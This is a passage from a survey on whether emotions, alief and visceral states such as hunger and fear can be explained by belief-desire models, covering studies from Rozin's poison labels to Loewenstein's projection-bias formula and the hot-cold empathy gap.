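The experimenters took great care to remove any real doubt. In one procedure, quoted in Spencer Wright's blog post *The effect of total bullshit*, fifty people saw two brown bottles of white powder. The experimenter told them that both held sugar, that the bottles were new and that neither label had ever been on another bottle. One label read "Sucrose (Table sugar)" and the other "Sodium Cyanide", with a red "Poison" sticker below it. The experimenter stirred half a spoonful from each bottle into a separate cup of water, and participants marked on a 200-millimetre line how much they would like to drink from each cup.

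Forty-one of the fifty participants preferred the cup from the bottle labelled as sugar, and on average participants rated the other cup about 31 points lower. When the experimenters asked why, participants most often mentioned the label or gave no answer, and only one suggested that the bottle might contain cyanide.

In a second version, participants watched the experimenter fill both bottles from a box of shop-bought sugar, then labelled the bottles themselves. The gap shrank to 16.5 points, but this is hard to interpret. The new cyanide label was mistakenly missing its "Poison" sticker, so it may have been less alarming. At first, the experimenters also gave the second version only to people who had shown a substantial preference in the first, which probably made the gap larger than it would have been for everyone. In a 1990 follow-up, *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal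 Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Bonnie Ross found that some people were reluctant even when the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison".

If an intentional model includes these people's knowledge that both cups held sugar water, it predicts a roughly even split, because they had no reason to prefer either cup. The actual split was 41 to 9. Those who mentioned the label identified the cause more accurately than the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, since the label was what the experimenters had deliberately varied. But they didn't think it was a good reason. *Head versus heart*, a later study of such reactions, reports that participants often laugh at themselves or almost apologise.

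These disgust reactions are less automatic than the goose's pull. Simpson, Anthony and colleagues (2007) thought the original fudge study had methodological problems. In *Food-related contextual factors substantially modify the disgust response*, they showed 105 people photographs of chocolate, faeces, chocolate shaped like faeces, and inedible things such as a jumper. Participants rated how disgusting each object was in general and as possible food. Thinking of the objects as food substantially changed the response, which wouldn't happen if the shape alone triggered a fixed amount of disgust.

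### Is alief anything new?

In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2008) introduced the term "alief" for the mental state behind such reactions. An alief links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move in a certain way by association, so that something in the surroundings, or a thought, sets off all three together. Her first example is the Skywalk, a glass-floored walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe that the glass will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it, but they also "alieve" something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" In another example, Gendler had left her wallet at home and was borrowing cash from a friend. While explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she began looking for it in her bag to put the money away.

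Gendler argues that these cases don't fit any of the familiar ways of acting against a belief. The visitors aren't deceiving themselves, because they readily say that the walkway is safe. They aren't taking a gamble either. Gendler can't have forgotten that her wallet was missing, because she was talking about it at the time. She also denies that alief is an odd kind of belief or imagining. Believing or imagining something means regarding it as true in some way, and she uses the "not poison" label to argue that an alief doesn't require this.

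Kwong's *Resisting Aliefs* (2012) replied that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of her cases. Albahari's *Alief or belief?* (2013) reports that some philosophers go further and hold that belief explains all of them. The fudge case supports the critics, because someone may know that the fudge is harmless but expect it to disgust her and want to avoid that. Her disgust would then be an expected emotion that she counts against eating the fudge, and refusing would be sensible. This explanation doesn't work for the wallet, because no desire makes it sensible to look for something where one knows it isn't. But "force of habit" explains the search well enough without a new kind of mental state.

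Gendler anticipated the objection that an alief is just a thought, a feeling and an impulse under one name. She replied that the linked cluster may be more basic than its parts and that beliefs and desires may develop out of such clusters, as when a baby associates its mother with warmth and with pursing its lips to drink. Her examples are of adults, so they can't show whether she is right about development.

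The new term "alief" adds little to prediction. Nobody would expect from beliefs alone that a "not poison" label would put people off. Someone who knew how strongly people associate the word "poison" with danger might have guessed it, but wouldn't have needed the idea of alief. Gendler's proposal would be more useful if somebody showed that the three parts of an alief appear and disappear together, for example that visitors who got used to the view from the Skywalk lost their fear and their urge to retreat at the same time.

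### Kicking a door for no reason

Most of Gendler's examples are hesitations or slips. In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse had drawn attention to full-blown actions that also seem to lack a reason. She called them arational. As Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, set out her view, such an action meets three conditions:

1. The person does it intentionally.
2. She doesn't do it for a reason. She wants to do it, but not because she believes it will achieve something else she values.
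3. She wouldn't have done it if she hadn't been in the grip of an emotion.

Hursthouse's examples include kicking a door in anger, jumping up and down for joy, covering one's face in the dark out of shame, gouging holes in a hated person's picture, and rolling around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief. She thought people often do such things without wanting to express the emotion or expecting to enjoy the act. She accepted the usual explanation of running from a bull, which is that the runner wants to stay alive and believes that running will help.

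If she is right, Davidson's account doesn't cover every intentional action. Müller and Wong, in *Which emotional behaviors are actions?*, point out that people can control whether they jump for joy, but can't simply stop their voices dropping when they are sad. So it isn't enough to dismiss actions such as jumping for joy as reflexes, like a scream of terror. The problem may not depend on emotion. Pacherie (2002), in *Emotion and Action*, mentions a thinker who gets up and paces the room without having formed an intention to, and a well-drilled soldier who wants to start a mutiny but can't stop himself clicking his heels when an officer calls him to attention.

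The philosopher Michael Smith replied in 1998 that Hursthouse had overlooked the simplest belief and desire. The widower wants to roll around in his wife's clothes and believes he can do so just by doing what he is doing. Smith admitted that this tells us very little, and added that grief explains where such a strange desire comes from. Scarantino and Nielsen object that a man with a fetish for the clothes could have the same belief and desire without grief, so this pair can't be what makes the widower's action emotional. They also mention a man who keeps shooting the dog that attacked his daughter long after it is clearly dead, which he wouldn't do if he were acting only on a desire to kill it.

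Peter Goldie argued in 2000 that Smith's desires needed more explanation. Suppose Jane hates Joan and scratches out the eyes in a photograph of her. Jane's hatred easily explains why she would want to scratch out Joan's eyes, but not why she would want to damage a piece of paper. Goldie answered that Jane has a wish, meaning that she desires to hurt Joan and imagines doing it. She is too civilised to attack Joan, so she attacks the photograph. But people imagine many things without acting them out, so the wish doesn't explain why Jane picks up the photograph. Goldie also conceded that someone who kicks a table in anger may just be venting on the nearest thing, in which case Hursthouse's explanation is probably better.

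Sabine Döring (2003) dropped the belief and desire from the explanation and argued that an emotion's affect, the way it feels, can move a person by itself. Fear presents something as dangerous, so the frightened person can aim at safety. Grief presents a loss that nobody can undo, so it gives the widower no aim, and the feeling alone drives him to the clothes. Scarantino and Nielsen reply that many feelings, such as the feeling of air from a ceiling fan, don't move anyone to act. Döring doesn't explain why emotional feelings are different.

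They propose instead that an emotion is a tendency to pursue a certain kind of goal, which takes priority over whatever else the person is doing. In anger, the goal is to remove an obstacle the person blames for something, and in fear, it is to avoid a danger. The person still has some control over whether and how to pursue the goal, but less as the emotion grows stronger. On this view, some of the actions Hursthouse describes do have a purpose. For example, ruffling a lover's hair is a way of being close to them.

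When something blocks the goal, the person may do something else instead. Biologists call this displacement in animals. A male stickleback that meets a rival at the border of their territories has urges both to attack and to flee, and may start digging. Scarantino and Nielsen compare kicking a door to the stickleback's digging because the door, unlike Jane's photograph of Joan, needn't represent anyone. The comparison doesn't supply a mechanism, because biologists disagree about what causes displacement. Some have suggested that blocked motivation spills over into another activity, others that two conflicting urges cancel out and release a third, and others that the animal is anxious.

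To see how much each theory would help someone predict behaviour, suppose a man's boss shouts at him over the phone, and a moment later the man kicks his office door.

| Account | What one could predict beforehand | What it only redescribes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hursthouse | He won't kick the door unless an emotion grips him | "He was in the grip of anger" would fit any angry act |
| Smith | Nothing, unless one already knows what anger makes him want to do | "He wanted to kick the door", inferred from the kick |
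| Goldie | He might attack a photograph of his boss if he had one | The kick, which is just venting |
| Döring | He is more likely to do something pointless if his anger gives him nothing to aim at | "The feeling moved him", whatever he does |
| Scarantino and Nielsen | He is more likely to lash out at something else if he can't confront his boss | Why he kicks the door instead of lighting a cigarette |

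The last account is the most useful for predicting behaviour. An experimenter could test it by making people angry, letting only half of them answer back, and seeing which group treats the furniture more roughly. Scarantino and Nielsen relied on examples and animal studies and didn't run such a test. They also accept that someone who punches a wall may be trying to intimidate an onlooker, venting, or both, so the account could be made to fit almost any result.

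A later paper, *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*, defends the belief-desire account by arguing that emotions directly change what people want and how strongly they want it. It discusses Scarantino's example against such accounts, in which a tiger escapes at a circus. Matt and his twin both want to avoid being eaten, and both remember from a documentary that they should avoid eye contact and sudden movements. Matt panics, stares at the tiger and runs wildly. His twin, a soldier whose training has left him unable to feel fear, walks calmly to the exit. Scarantino concluded that something other than beliefs and desires must explain the difference.

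The defence is that the two men no longer have the same desires. Fear makes Matt want to be safe, but it also directly gives him a strong desire to run, so he doesn't have to work out how to reach safety. It may also weaken other desires, such as a desire to look brave. His trembling and sweating are separate effects of fear on his body.

Scarantino and Nielsen had already rejected a similar reply as ad hoc, because one can always say that an emotional desire was stronger and cite the action as proof. The objection no longer holds if someone can establish beforehand how much a given emotion changes a given desire, as economists had been trying to do for hunger and craving. If anger reliably strengthens people's desire to hit things, knowing that the man is angry helps to predict the kick.

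### Why Bob punched the wall

Psychologists have also studied how non-philosophers explain such actions. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2016), in *Emotions in lay explanations of behavior*, asked 100 people online what a man called Bob might have done because he was happy, calm, angry, sad or surprised. For anger, the most common answer was that he hit someone or something, most often a wall. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely Bob would have been to do the same thing without the emotion. Across all five emotions, the ratings for the most common answers averaged 3.08, a little below the middle of the scale. Hursthouse's third condition requires the emotion to be essential to the action. Participants thought it made a difference but didn't treat it as essential.

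Another 100 people saw only the actions, such as punching a wall, crying or sitting down, and explained why Bob had done them. About 40 per cent of their explanations named an emotion, and another 11 per cent gave an event likely to cause one, such as the death of his dog. About 11 per cent mentioned a belief or a desire.

A third group of 100 gave each of twenty actions four ratings from 0 to 100, for how likely it was that a belief, a desire, an emotion or the situation had caused it. The researchers sorted the ratings into four typical patterns. In the pattern for plainly intentional acts, such as watering plants or stealing peaches, desire averaged 79.5, belief 26.7 and emotion 20.0. In a more mixed pattern, typical of inviting Sue to lunch and buying everyone a round of drinks, emotion averaged 66.6 and desire 63.6.

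People are therefore willing to cite emotions as causes of intentional actions, though the instructions may have encouraged them. Before rating, participants read that emotions make people do things, with the example that Bob ran away because he was scared. The ratings also reveal little about what an action requires, as the low scores for belief show. Nobody can deliberately water a plant without some beliefs about plants and water, but these are too obvious to be worth mentioning. A low score for emotion may likewise mean only that citing it would be uninformative. The results also don't decide between Hursthouse and her critics, because someone who says that Bob punched the wall out of anger hasn't said whether the anger caused the punch by giving him a desire.

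### Routines that look like goals

In a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) raised a broader doubt about explaining behaviour by its apparent purpose. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from a phrase of the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar and fat because calories were once scarce. People still have that taste where calories are plentiful and too many are harmful, so they eat ice cream that does nothing for their survival or number of descendants. Yudkowsky concluded that people carry out the adaptations evolution left them with, rather than pursue the result that made those adaptations successful.

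This is a warning against treating evolution's "purpose" as the person's own goal. It isn't an objection to intentional models in general, because someone who eats ice cream usually does want it. But if a creature's purpose is taken to be leaving descendants, the warning does count against Dennett's advice to start with the desires the creature ought to have given its purpose.

Scott Alexander (2011) went further in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, which imagines a robot that moves about, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. An observer would naturally think it wants to rid the world of blue things. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. A robot that wanted less blue would destroy the projector, but this one fires at the hologram on every visit. It would keep firing even if it had a separate module as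 intelligent as a human, which understood holograms but couldn't change the program. Alexander concluded that the robot isn't trying to minimise anything, and used it to introduce a series of posts about seeing people in a similar way.

The hologram is a good test because the two explanations predict different behaviour, as they do when someone takes away the goose's egg. The first shot proves little, since the robot might have mistaken the hologram for a solid object. It is hard to believe the robot is still making that mistake after ten useless shots, and harder once the intelligent module knows what a hologram is. An interpreter could still say that the robot wants to fire at whatever looks blue, but that means choosing the desire to fit the behaviour, as with Dennett's lectern.

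The argument is weaker as an account of people. Alexander's readers know that the robot has no goal because he told them how it works, and he also stipulated that nothing it learns can affect what it does. With real creatures, we have to test whether this is so, and even the wasps gave mixed results. What people know usually affects what they do, though not always completely. Visitors to the Skywalk are afraid, but many still walk to the middle because they believe the glass will hold. The man who kicks his office door does so even though he knows it has done nothing to him, but he would probably stop if someone told him that a child was asleep on the other side.

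## 1996 to 2007: economists model hunger, craving and fear

Early economists wrote a lot about passion. In 1759 Adam Smith described a man who trembles at the height of it because he is about to break rules he had resolved to keep "in all his cool hours". Most twentieth-century economists left such conflicts to psychologists. Nobody could measure pleasure or desire directly, and methods like Ramsey's let economists work out the strength of a preference from choices alone, so they had little need to ask what anyone felt. Rick and Loewenstein (2008) explain in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* that economic theory allowed emotions to be a source of utility, but that most economists thought studying them in detail was outside their field. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, judged that the resulting theory of choice couldn't account for automatic and emotional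 processes.

### Visceral factors

In *Out of Control*, the American economist George Loewenstein (1996) tried to bring these processes into the theory. He wanted to explain why people act against their own interests while fully aware of it, as when a former heroin addict rushes out to buy the drug knowing that it will be a disaster. Loewenstein attributed this to visceral factors, which include hunger, craving, pain, fear and anger. A visceral factor feels good or (more often) bad in itself, and it also changes how much a person wants other things. Visceral factors differ from tastes because they can come and go within hours, in ways that depend predictably on circumstances. Eating ends a person's hunger, for example, while her taste for barbecued chicken may last for decades.

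As a visceral factor grows stronger, it narrows attention to whatever would relieve it. Cocaine addicts report that food, sleep, money, family and even survival stop mattering during a binge. Visceral factors also narrow attention to the present and to oneself. A hungry person makes short-sighted choices between food now and food later. Interrogators know that hunger, pain or lack of sleep can make strong-willed people betray their friends.

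Loewenstein thought that the focus on the present applied only to goods that would relieve the feeling, so a hungry person would be no more impatient than anyone else about money. In a later experiment, described in the Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry*, people either fasted for ten hours or ate within two hours of the test, then made 35 choices, such as five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours. Hunger made people less willing to wait for food, and roughly a quarter of this effect spilled over to other goods, which suggests that the impatience is not limited to goods that relieve hunger.

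The strength of the feeling also matters. People handle weak visceral factors sensibly, as when someone who feels sleepy leaves work early. They struggle with stronger ones, and may put the alarm clock across the bedroom to force themselves up. At the highest intensity there may be no decision to explain, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel. Loewenstein thought decision theory worked best for dispassionate choices, and that older psychological theories of drives worked better when feelings were most intense.

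He also cited a woman who had gained more than a hundred pounds after brain surgery. At lunchtime an examiner asked whether she was hungry and whether she would like a steak, and she said no to both. A few minutes later the doors opened on a room where other patients were eating. She rushed to the table, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. The examiner called her back and repeated the questions, and she again said no. Someone who assumed that she wanted food would have predicted her behaviour, but she couldn't have given that explanation herself. Her case shows that a person with brain damage can eat eagerly while denying hunger, but not how often this happens in healthy people.

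### Before and after the feeling

Loewenstein's other main claim was that people underestimate visceral factors when they aren't feeling them. In a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski, most pregnant women said they would prefer to give birth without anaesthesia, but most changed their minds after labour began, including women who had given birth before. None changed their minds as labour approached, which suggests that the pain itself changed their minds.

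Loewenstein thought people were prone to two mistakes here, which can have opposite effects. They may not care at bedtime how unpleasant it will be to get up, and so readily put the alarm clock across the room. They may also fail to foresee that they will switch it off and go back to sleep, in which case they see no need to move it.

He argued that memory doesn't help much because people can't recall a past pain the way they can recall a tune. In a survey by the psychologist Stephen Morley, 59 per cent of people recalling a painful event remembered something of how the pain felt, 41 per cent remembered nothing of the sensation, and nobody felt the pain again. The evidence from childbirth was less clear. About half the studies found that women remembered the pain accurately or slightly exaggerated it, while the rest found that they underestimated it.

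If Loewenstein was right, people may misunderstand their own past behaviour. A researcher who had interviewed hundreds of victims of Stalin's terror told him that some of those who had betrayed friends or family were still haunted by it years later. Their interrogators had kept them awake or made them stand in one position for hours, and they couldn't understand why they had given in to methods that now seemed so mild. They remembered their beliefs and values at the time, but could no longer feel the exhaustion that had overridden them.

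### Expected and immediate emotions

A dieter hesitating over a slice of cake may expect to feel guilty if she eats it. This is an expected emotion, a thought about a future feeling, and she can weigh it against the taste. If she values the taste at 8, the guilt at minus 5 and an apple at 4, the cake is worth 3 and she should take the apple. She may also crave the cake or still be upset about a phone call. These are immediate emotions, which she feels as she decides, and they can affect her choice without entering the calculation.

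Expected emotions therefore fit a utility model, though expected regret can make choices inconsistent. Rick and Loewenstein illustrate this with three gambles whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely events occurs.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Each gamble has an expected value of $20. Someone who chooses B over A will miss out on $20 if event 3 occurs, while someone who chooses A over B will miss out on only $10 if either of the other events occurs. A person who minds one large regret more than two small ones will prefer A to B. By the same reasoning, she will prefer B to C and C to A, so her preferences are circular even though she considers consequences carefully. The evidence that people choose this way is modest, and regret may matter only when the way a choice is presented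 draws attention to it.

People can also be wrong about what they will feel. In a study of subway passengers, those leaving a station expected to feel more regret if they missed a train by one minute than by five. Among passengers who had just missed a train, the margin made no difference to their regret. The utility model can allow for this mistake by using the regret a person expects rather than the regret she will feel.

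Immediate emotions are harder to include. An investor may learn from an integral emotion, such as her fear at the thought of a share losing value, how much she would mind the loss, though economists usually assumed that people already knew their own tastes. An incidental emotion carries no information about the options, so if it changes her decision, she is responding to something other than the consequences of her choice. Experimenters from 2000 onwards tried to establish that incidental emotions do change decisions.

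### Why fear takes little notice of the odds

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued that people facing a risk judge how likely and how bad the outcomes are, and also feel fear, worry or dread. When the two conflict, the feeling often determines what they do. The hypothesis is useful to a forecaster only if fear depends on more than this judgement, because otherwise the forecaster could ignore fear.

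Fear seems to depend little on probability. In several experiments, people waited through a countdown that might end in a painful electric shock. Their hearts beat faster and their skin conducted electricity better when they expected a stronger shock, but the stated chance of a shock made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggested that fear responds to a mental picture of the outcome, and the picture of a shock is the same whether its probability is 10 per cent or 90. People also picture winning the lottery in much the same way whether the odds are one in ten million or one in ten thousand.

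Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found the same pattern when they asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk. Participants would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance, both close to the expected loss. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a brief but painful shock and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. The amounts for the shock are hard to explain if participants were paying only to avoid the shock itself. But they may also have been paying to avoid worrying about it, and people do mention peace of mind when they explain why they buy protection. If so, their choices were still about consequences, and the mistake would be to leave worry out of those consequences.

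Explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals works less well when people pay more for less coverage. In one study, participants would pay slightly more for flight insurance covering death from terrorism than for insurance covering death from any cause, which includes terrorism. Loewenstein and colleagues attributed the difference to the vivid image of a terrorist attack. Floods usually evoke weaker images, and flood insurance is hard to sell even at heavily subsidised prices. People who know a flood victim are more likely to buy it, and a study found that this held after controlling for how likely they thought a flood was.

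Fear also grows as the danger approaches. Ned Welch, one of the four authors of *Risk as Feelings*, offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. When the day came, he let everyone reconsider. Six of the nine volunteers backed out, while none of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. If the students had just been unsure, some of the refusers might have changed their minds too. In a second version, half the students watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* before first deciding, and fewer of them volunteered than in the other half. Nine volunteers are very few, but the result illustrates the difficulty for an intentional model. The joke, the dollar and the audience had not changed, so a model based on these alone would predict that the volunteers would go ahead, as they apparently expected to themselves.

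### The Iowa gambling task

Fear doesn't always interfere with good decisions. The neuroscientists Antoine Bechara and Antonio Damasio, with two colleagues, argued in 1997 that people need feelings to choose well. They tested healthy people and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, on a card game now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players turned over cards from any of four decks to win pretend money. Two decks paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who kept choosing them would lose overall. The other two paid only $50 a card but were better in the long run.

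Both groups avoided the $100 decks after a large loss, but the patients returned to them sooner and often went bankrupt, even though they reportedly understood the game and wanted to win. As the game went on, healthy players began to sweat slightly just before taking a card from a risky deck, but the patients didn't. Damasio concluded that bodily reactions, which he called somatic markers, normally sum up the likely consequences of an option and steer people away from bad ones.

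Bechara and his colleagues also claimed that healthy players began to favour the good decks before they could say which decks were better. If so, the players' beliefs about the decks can't explain the switch. But in 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players in more detail during the game and found that they knew more than Bechara's team had claimed. Players who favoured the good decks generally knew enough to explain why, so an ordinary intentional model could account for their choices by their desire to win and their beliefs about which decks to avoid. They may also have felt uneasy about the bad decks, but their success doesn't show that the unease came before the knowledge or was necessary.

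The patients' choices remain harder to explain if they knew which decks were bad. But brain damage can affect several abilities at once, and Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledged that studies of such patients can't prove that a lack of fear causes bad decisions. They also pointed out that fearless patients would have beaten the healthy players if the risky decks had paid more in the long run.

### A formula for projection bias

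*Out of Control* gave a general account of how people mispredict their feelings. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the idea into a formula in 2003. They proposed that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much, so that their predictions lie somewhere between what they will want and what they want now:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − a) × u(c, s) + a × u(c, s′)

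Here c is what the person will consume, s is the state she will be in at the time, and s′ is her state now. The function u gives the true utility of c in a given state, and ũ is her prediction of that utility. The number a measures the bias. If it is 0, she predicts correctly, and if it is 1, she assumes she will want exactly what she wants now.

Suppose a snack is worth 10 to a shopper when he is hungry and 2 when he is full. He is hungry now but is buying the snack to eat when he is full. If a is 0.5, he values it at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so he will buy it at a price of 4, although it will be worth only 2 to him when he eats it. A full shopper buying a snack to eat when he is hungry makes the opposite mistake. He also values it at 6, so he turns it down at a price of 8, although it would be worth 10 to him.

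People tend to buy more food when they are hungry, but this isn't completely clean evidence of projection bias, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. A hungry shopper may reasonably buy something extra to eat on the way home.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin also concluded from the formula that people will on average buy too many durable goods. A winter coat, for example, might give its owner an average of 2 units of satisfaction a day for 100 days, at a price equivalent to 250 units. It is worth only 200, so she shouldn't buy it. On a bitterly cold day, however, wearing the coat would be worth 4 to her that day. If a is 0.5, she expects an average of 3 a day, values the coat at 300 and buys it. On a mild day, when wearing it would be worth nothing to her, she values it at 100 and doesn't buy it. If she had only one chance to buy things, her mistakes would be as likely to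 prevent a worthwhile purchase as to cause an unwise one. But shops are open all winter, so a single cold day is enough for her to buy the coat, and returning it is more trouble than buying it.

Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang tested this in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), using real orders for cold-weather clothing and equipment. They found that customers were more likely to return an item if the weather had been colder on the day they ordered it, as one would expect if the cold had made them overestimate how much they would want it. The study also shows that the bias can persist outside experiments, when people are spending their own money.

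### How large is the hot-cold empathy gap?

Loewenstein calls people "hot" when an emotion or bodily need is strong and "cold" when it isn't. In a 2022 interview, Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect*, he described how hard it is for people in one state to imagine how they would behave in the other. This difficulty is called the hot-cold empathy gap, and projection bias is a way to quantify it.

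Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, measured the gap among 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each employee chose a free snack to be delivered in a week, either fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Half chose just after lunch, when most people are full, and half chose late in the afternoon, when most are hungry. Delivery was also set for one of these two times of day, which made four groups of 50. The table gives the percentage of each group who chose an unhealthy snack.

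| State when choosing | Delivery when hungry | Delivery when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

(The paper's own counts differ from these figures by one person in the 42 and 56 per cent groups.)

People took their future hunger into account, as both rows show, but their present hunger also influenced them. If the groups whose state didn't change represent what people really want when hungry and when full, the other two groups give an estimate of a. The share for hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full was 42 per cent, 16 points above the 26 per cent for people who were full both times. The full gap between hungry and full is 52 points, so a is about 0.3. The share for full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry was 22 points below the 78 per cent for people who were hungry both times, so a is about 0.4. These estimates are rough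 because the formula is about one person's utilities and the table gives shares of a group. The experimenters also used the time of day to indicate hunger, and people may be tired as well as hungry late in the afternoon.

A week later the experimenters returned and told everyone they could have any snack. Most of those who had asked for fruit now took something unhealthy, including 82 per cent of those who were hungry at the time. Hardly anyone switched to fruit. Even among people who were full on both occasions, the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26 to about 70 per cent. Projection bias can't explain this, because these people had also been full when they first chose. The rise was also larger than the effect of present hunger in either column of the table.

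Read and van Leeuwen explained it by the extra weight people give to immediate benefits. Suppose an apple is worth 25 when eaten and 200 later, through its effect on health, while a chocolate bar is worth 100 when eaten and 100 later. Someone who values future benefits at half their size will choose the bar if she is choosing for today, by 150 to 125. If she chooses a week ahead, all the benefits are in the future, and she will choose the apple, by 112.5 to 100.

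Loewenstein had already objected that this kind of explanation leaves out why a smell can make people impulsive, such as the scent of baking that biscuit shops blow into shopping malls. He pointed to Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have a small treat at once or wait for a better one. Children found it harder to wait when they could see either treat, but a photograph of the better treat helped them to wait. Loewenstein thought the real treats made them hungrier. The Amsterdam employees saw the snacks both times, so sight alone can't explain why they switched, but Loewenstein also thought that expecting food at any moment increases appetite. If so, employees who were full on both occasions may still have had more appetite on one than on the other.

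People misjudge thirst as well as hunger. Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein asked visitors to a campus gym about hikers lost without food or water. As Foster reports in the lecture notes *Predictably Misbehaving*, 52 per cent of those about to exercise thought the hikers would regret not packing water more than not packing food. Visitors who had just exercised, and were thirsty, were more likely to say water. They also thought they would be more bothered by thirst in the hikers' place.

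Rick and Loewenstein also describe a study in which Dan Ariely and Loewenstein asked men questions about sex. Some men answered in their ordinary state, and others while masturbating to erotic photographs. The aroused men were less likely to say they would use a condom, but just as likely to agree that a woman can get pregnant if the man withdraws before ejaculating. Arousal seems to have changed what they were willing to do without changing that belief. The men only said what they would do, so the study can't show which answers were closer to their real behaviour.

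### Predicting other people from one's own state

Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, argued that people predict how someone in a different emotional situation will react by first imagining their own reaction to that situation, then adjusting for differences between themselves and the other person. When they asked people to imagine what three hungry hikers lost in Alaska had felt, 79 per cent spontaneously mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place. If people do predict this way, errors about their own reactions will carry over to their predictions about others, even if the adjustment is perfect.

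An earlier experiment with coffee mugs supports this. People who own something usually want more for it than others will pay. On average, mug owners asked for $6.37, while people without mugs offered $1.85. Each group then estimated the other's price and was rewarded for accuracy. The owners' average guess was that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers' was that owners would ask for $4.39. If we treat owning a mug as a state, applying the projection-bias formula to these averages gives a value of about 0.45 for *a* for both groups.

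Later experiments have repeated the finding for thirst and cold, but also found limits to it. *We don't project our visceral states* (Bownds, 2012) describes a 2012 study in which people who were outdoors in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated others' thirst. Neither effect appeared when participants believed the others held opposing political views. In *Projection of visceral needs*, Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017) found that thirsty people attributed more thirst to others if they hadn't yet had a drink, so drinking may help people judge others' thirst more accurately.

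### Correcting the prediction

The empathy gap is an error by the person predicting behaviour, who may be predicting their own. After a large lunch, a man may forecast that he will want an apple at five, but by then he is hungry and chooses a chocolate bar. He may be doing exactly what he wants, in which case the mistake was his earlier forecast. A model that assumes his desires are the same at noon and at five will repeat that mistake, but one that includes his hunger can avoid it.

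The projection-bias model still explains behaviour by beliefs and goals. The hungry shopper buys too much because he wants food he will enjoy and wrongly believes that he will enjoy all of it. The formula gives the direction of his mistake and, once someone has estimated the parameter a, its size. Dennett's advice to revise downward from perfect rationality gave almost no guidance about which mistakes to expect. The formula also partly answers Scarantino and Nielsen's complaint that one can always invent a stronger desire after the fact. For example, Read and van Leeuwen could have used their table to predict the choices of another 200 employees before meeting them.

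If the hungry shopper knows how biased he is, he can correct his prediction. For example, he might predict that a snack will be worth 6 to him when he is full, while knowing that it is worth 10 to him now. If he has learned from past mistakes that his a is 0.5, he can subtract half of 10 from 6 and divide the result by 0.5 to get 2, the snack's true value to him when full. In practice he is unlikely to know a so precisely. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin warned that a may differ, for example, between thirst and cocaine addiction, or between a full person predicting hunger and a hungry person predicting fullness.

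The correction also requires knowing what state someone will be in. That is fairly easy for hunger at five o'clock, but much harder for anger or craving, which may depend on a chance remark or an old friend lighting a cigarette. And if a feeling is so strong that the person no longer chooses, as when a driver falls asleep, knowing how it changes her desires won't help.

People can make the correction without mathematics. A shopper who has learned that she buys too much when hungry can eat before she goes, even if she can't imagine being full. Abstinent alcoholics have a harder time, because their memory of the craving and the misery fades the longer they stay sober. According to the Polish writer Wiktor Osiatynski, whom Loewenstein cites, Alcoholics Anonymous helps by surrounding them with newcomers who can describe both from recent experience.

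## 2000 to 2026: does a passing emotion change an unrelated decision?

Hunger makes people want food, so a hungry shopper who buys too much is still acting on a desire that explains his behaviour. An incidental emotion has no such connection to the choice, because something else caused it. Suppose a woman watches a sad film and then pays a dollar more for a set of pens than she would have paid the day before, though her sadness gives her no reason to want pens. Psychologists call this a carryover effect. If carryover effects are large and common, they are the clearest case against intentional models, because someone could know everything she believed about pens and wanted from them and still mispredict what she would pay.

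She probably couldn't explain the extra dollar. If a friend asked, she might praise the colours. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned where the stockings lay on the table when explaining their choices.

How well an intentional model can explain this depends on how the sadness works. The film might leave her with a vague wish for a change, which buying something new would satisfy. An intentional model could include that wish once somebody had discovered it. But if the film raised the price she would pay without changing any belief or goal relevant to the pens, the model can't explain the increase.

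### Why fear and anger might have opposite effects

In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people newspaper stories meant to put them in a good or bad mood, then asked how many people die each year from causes such as heart attacks. Readers of the gloomy stories gave higher estimates. Many researchers drew the simple conclusion that people in a bad mood are more pessimistic.

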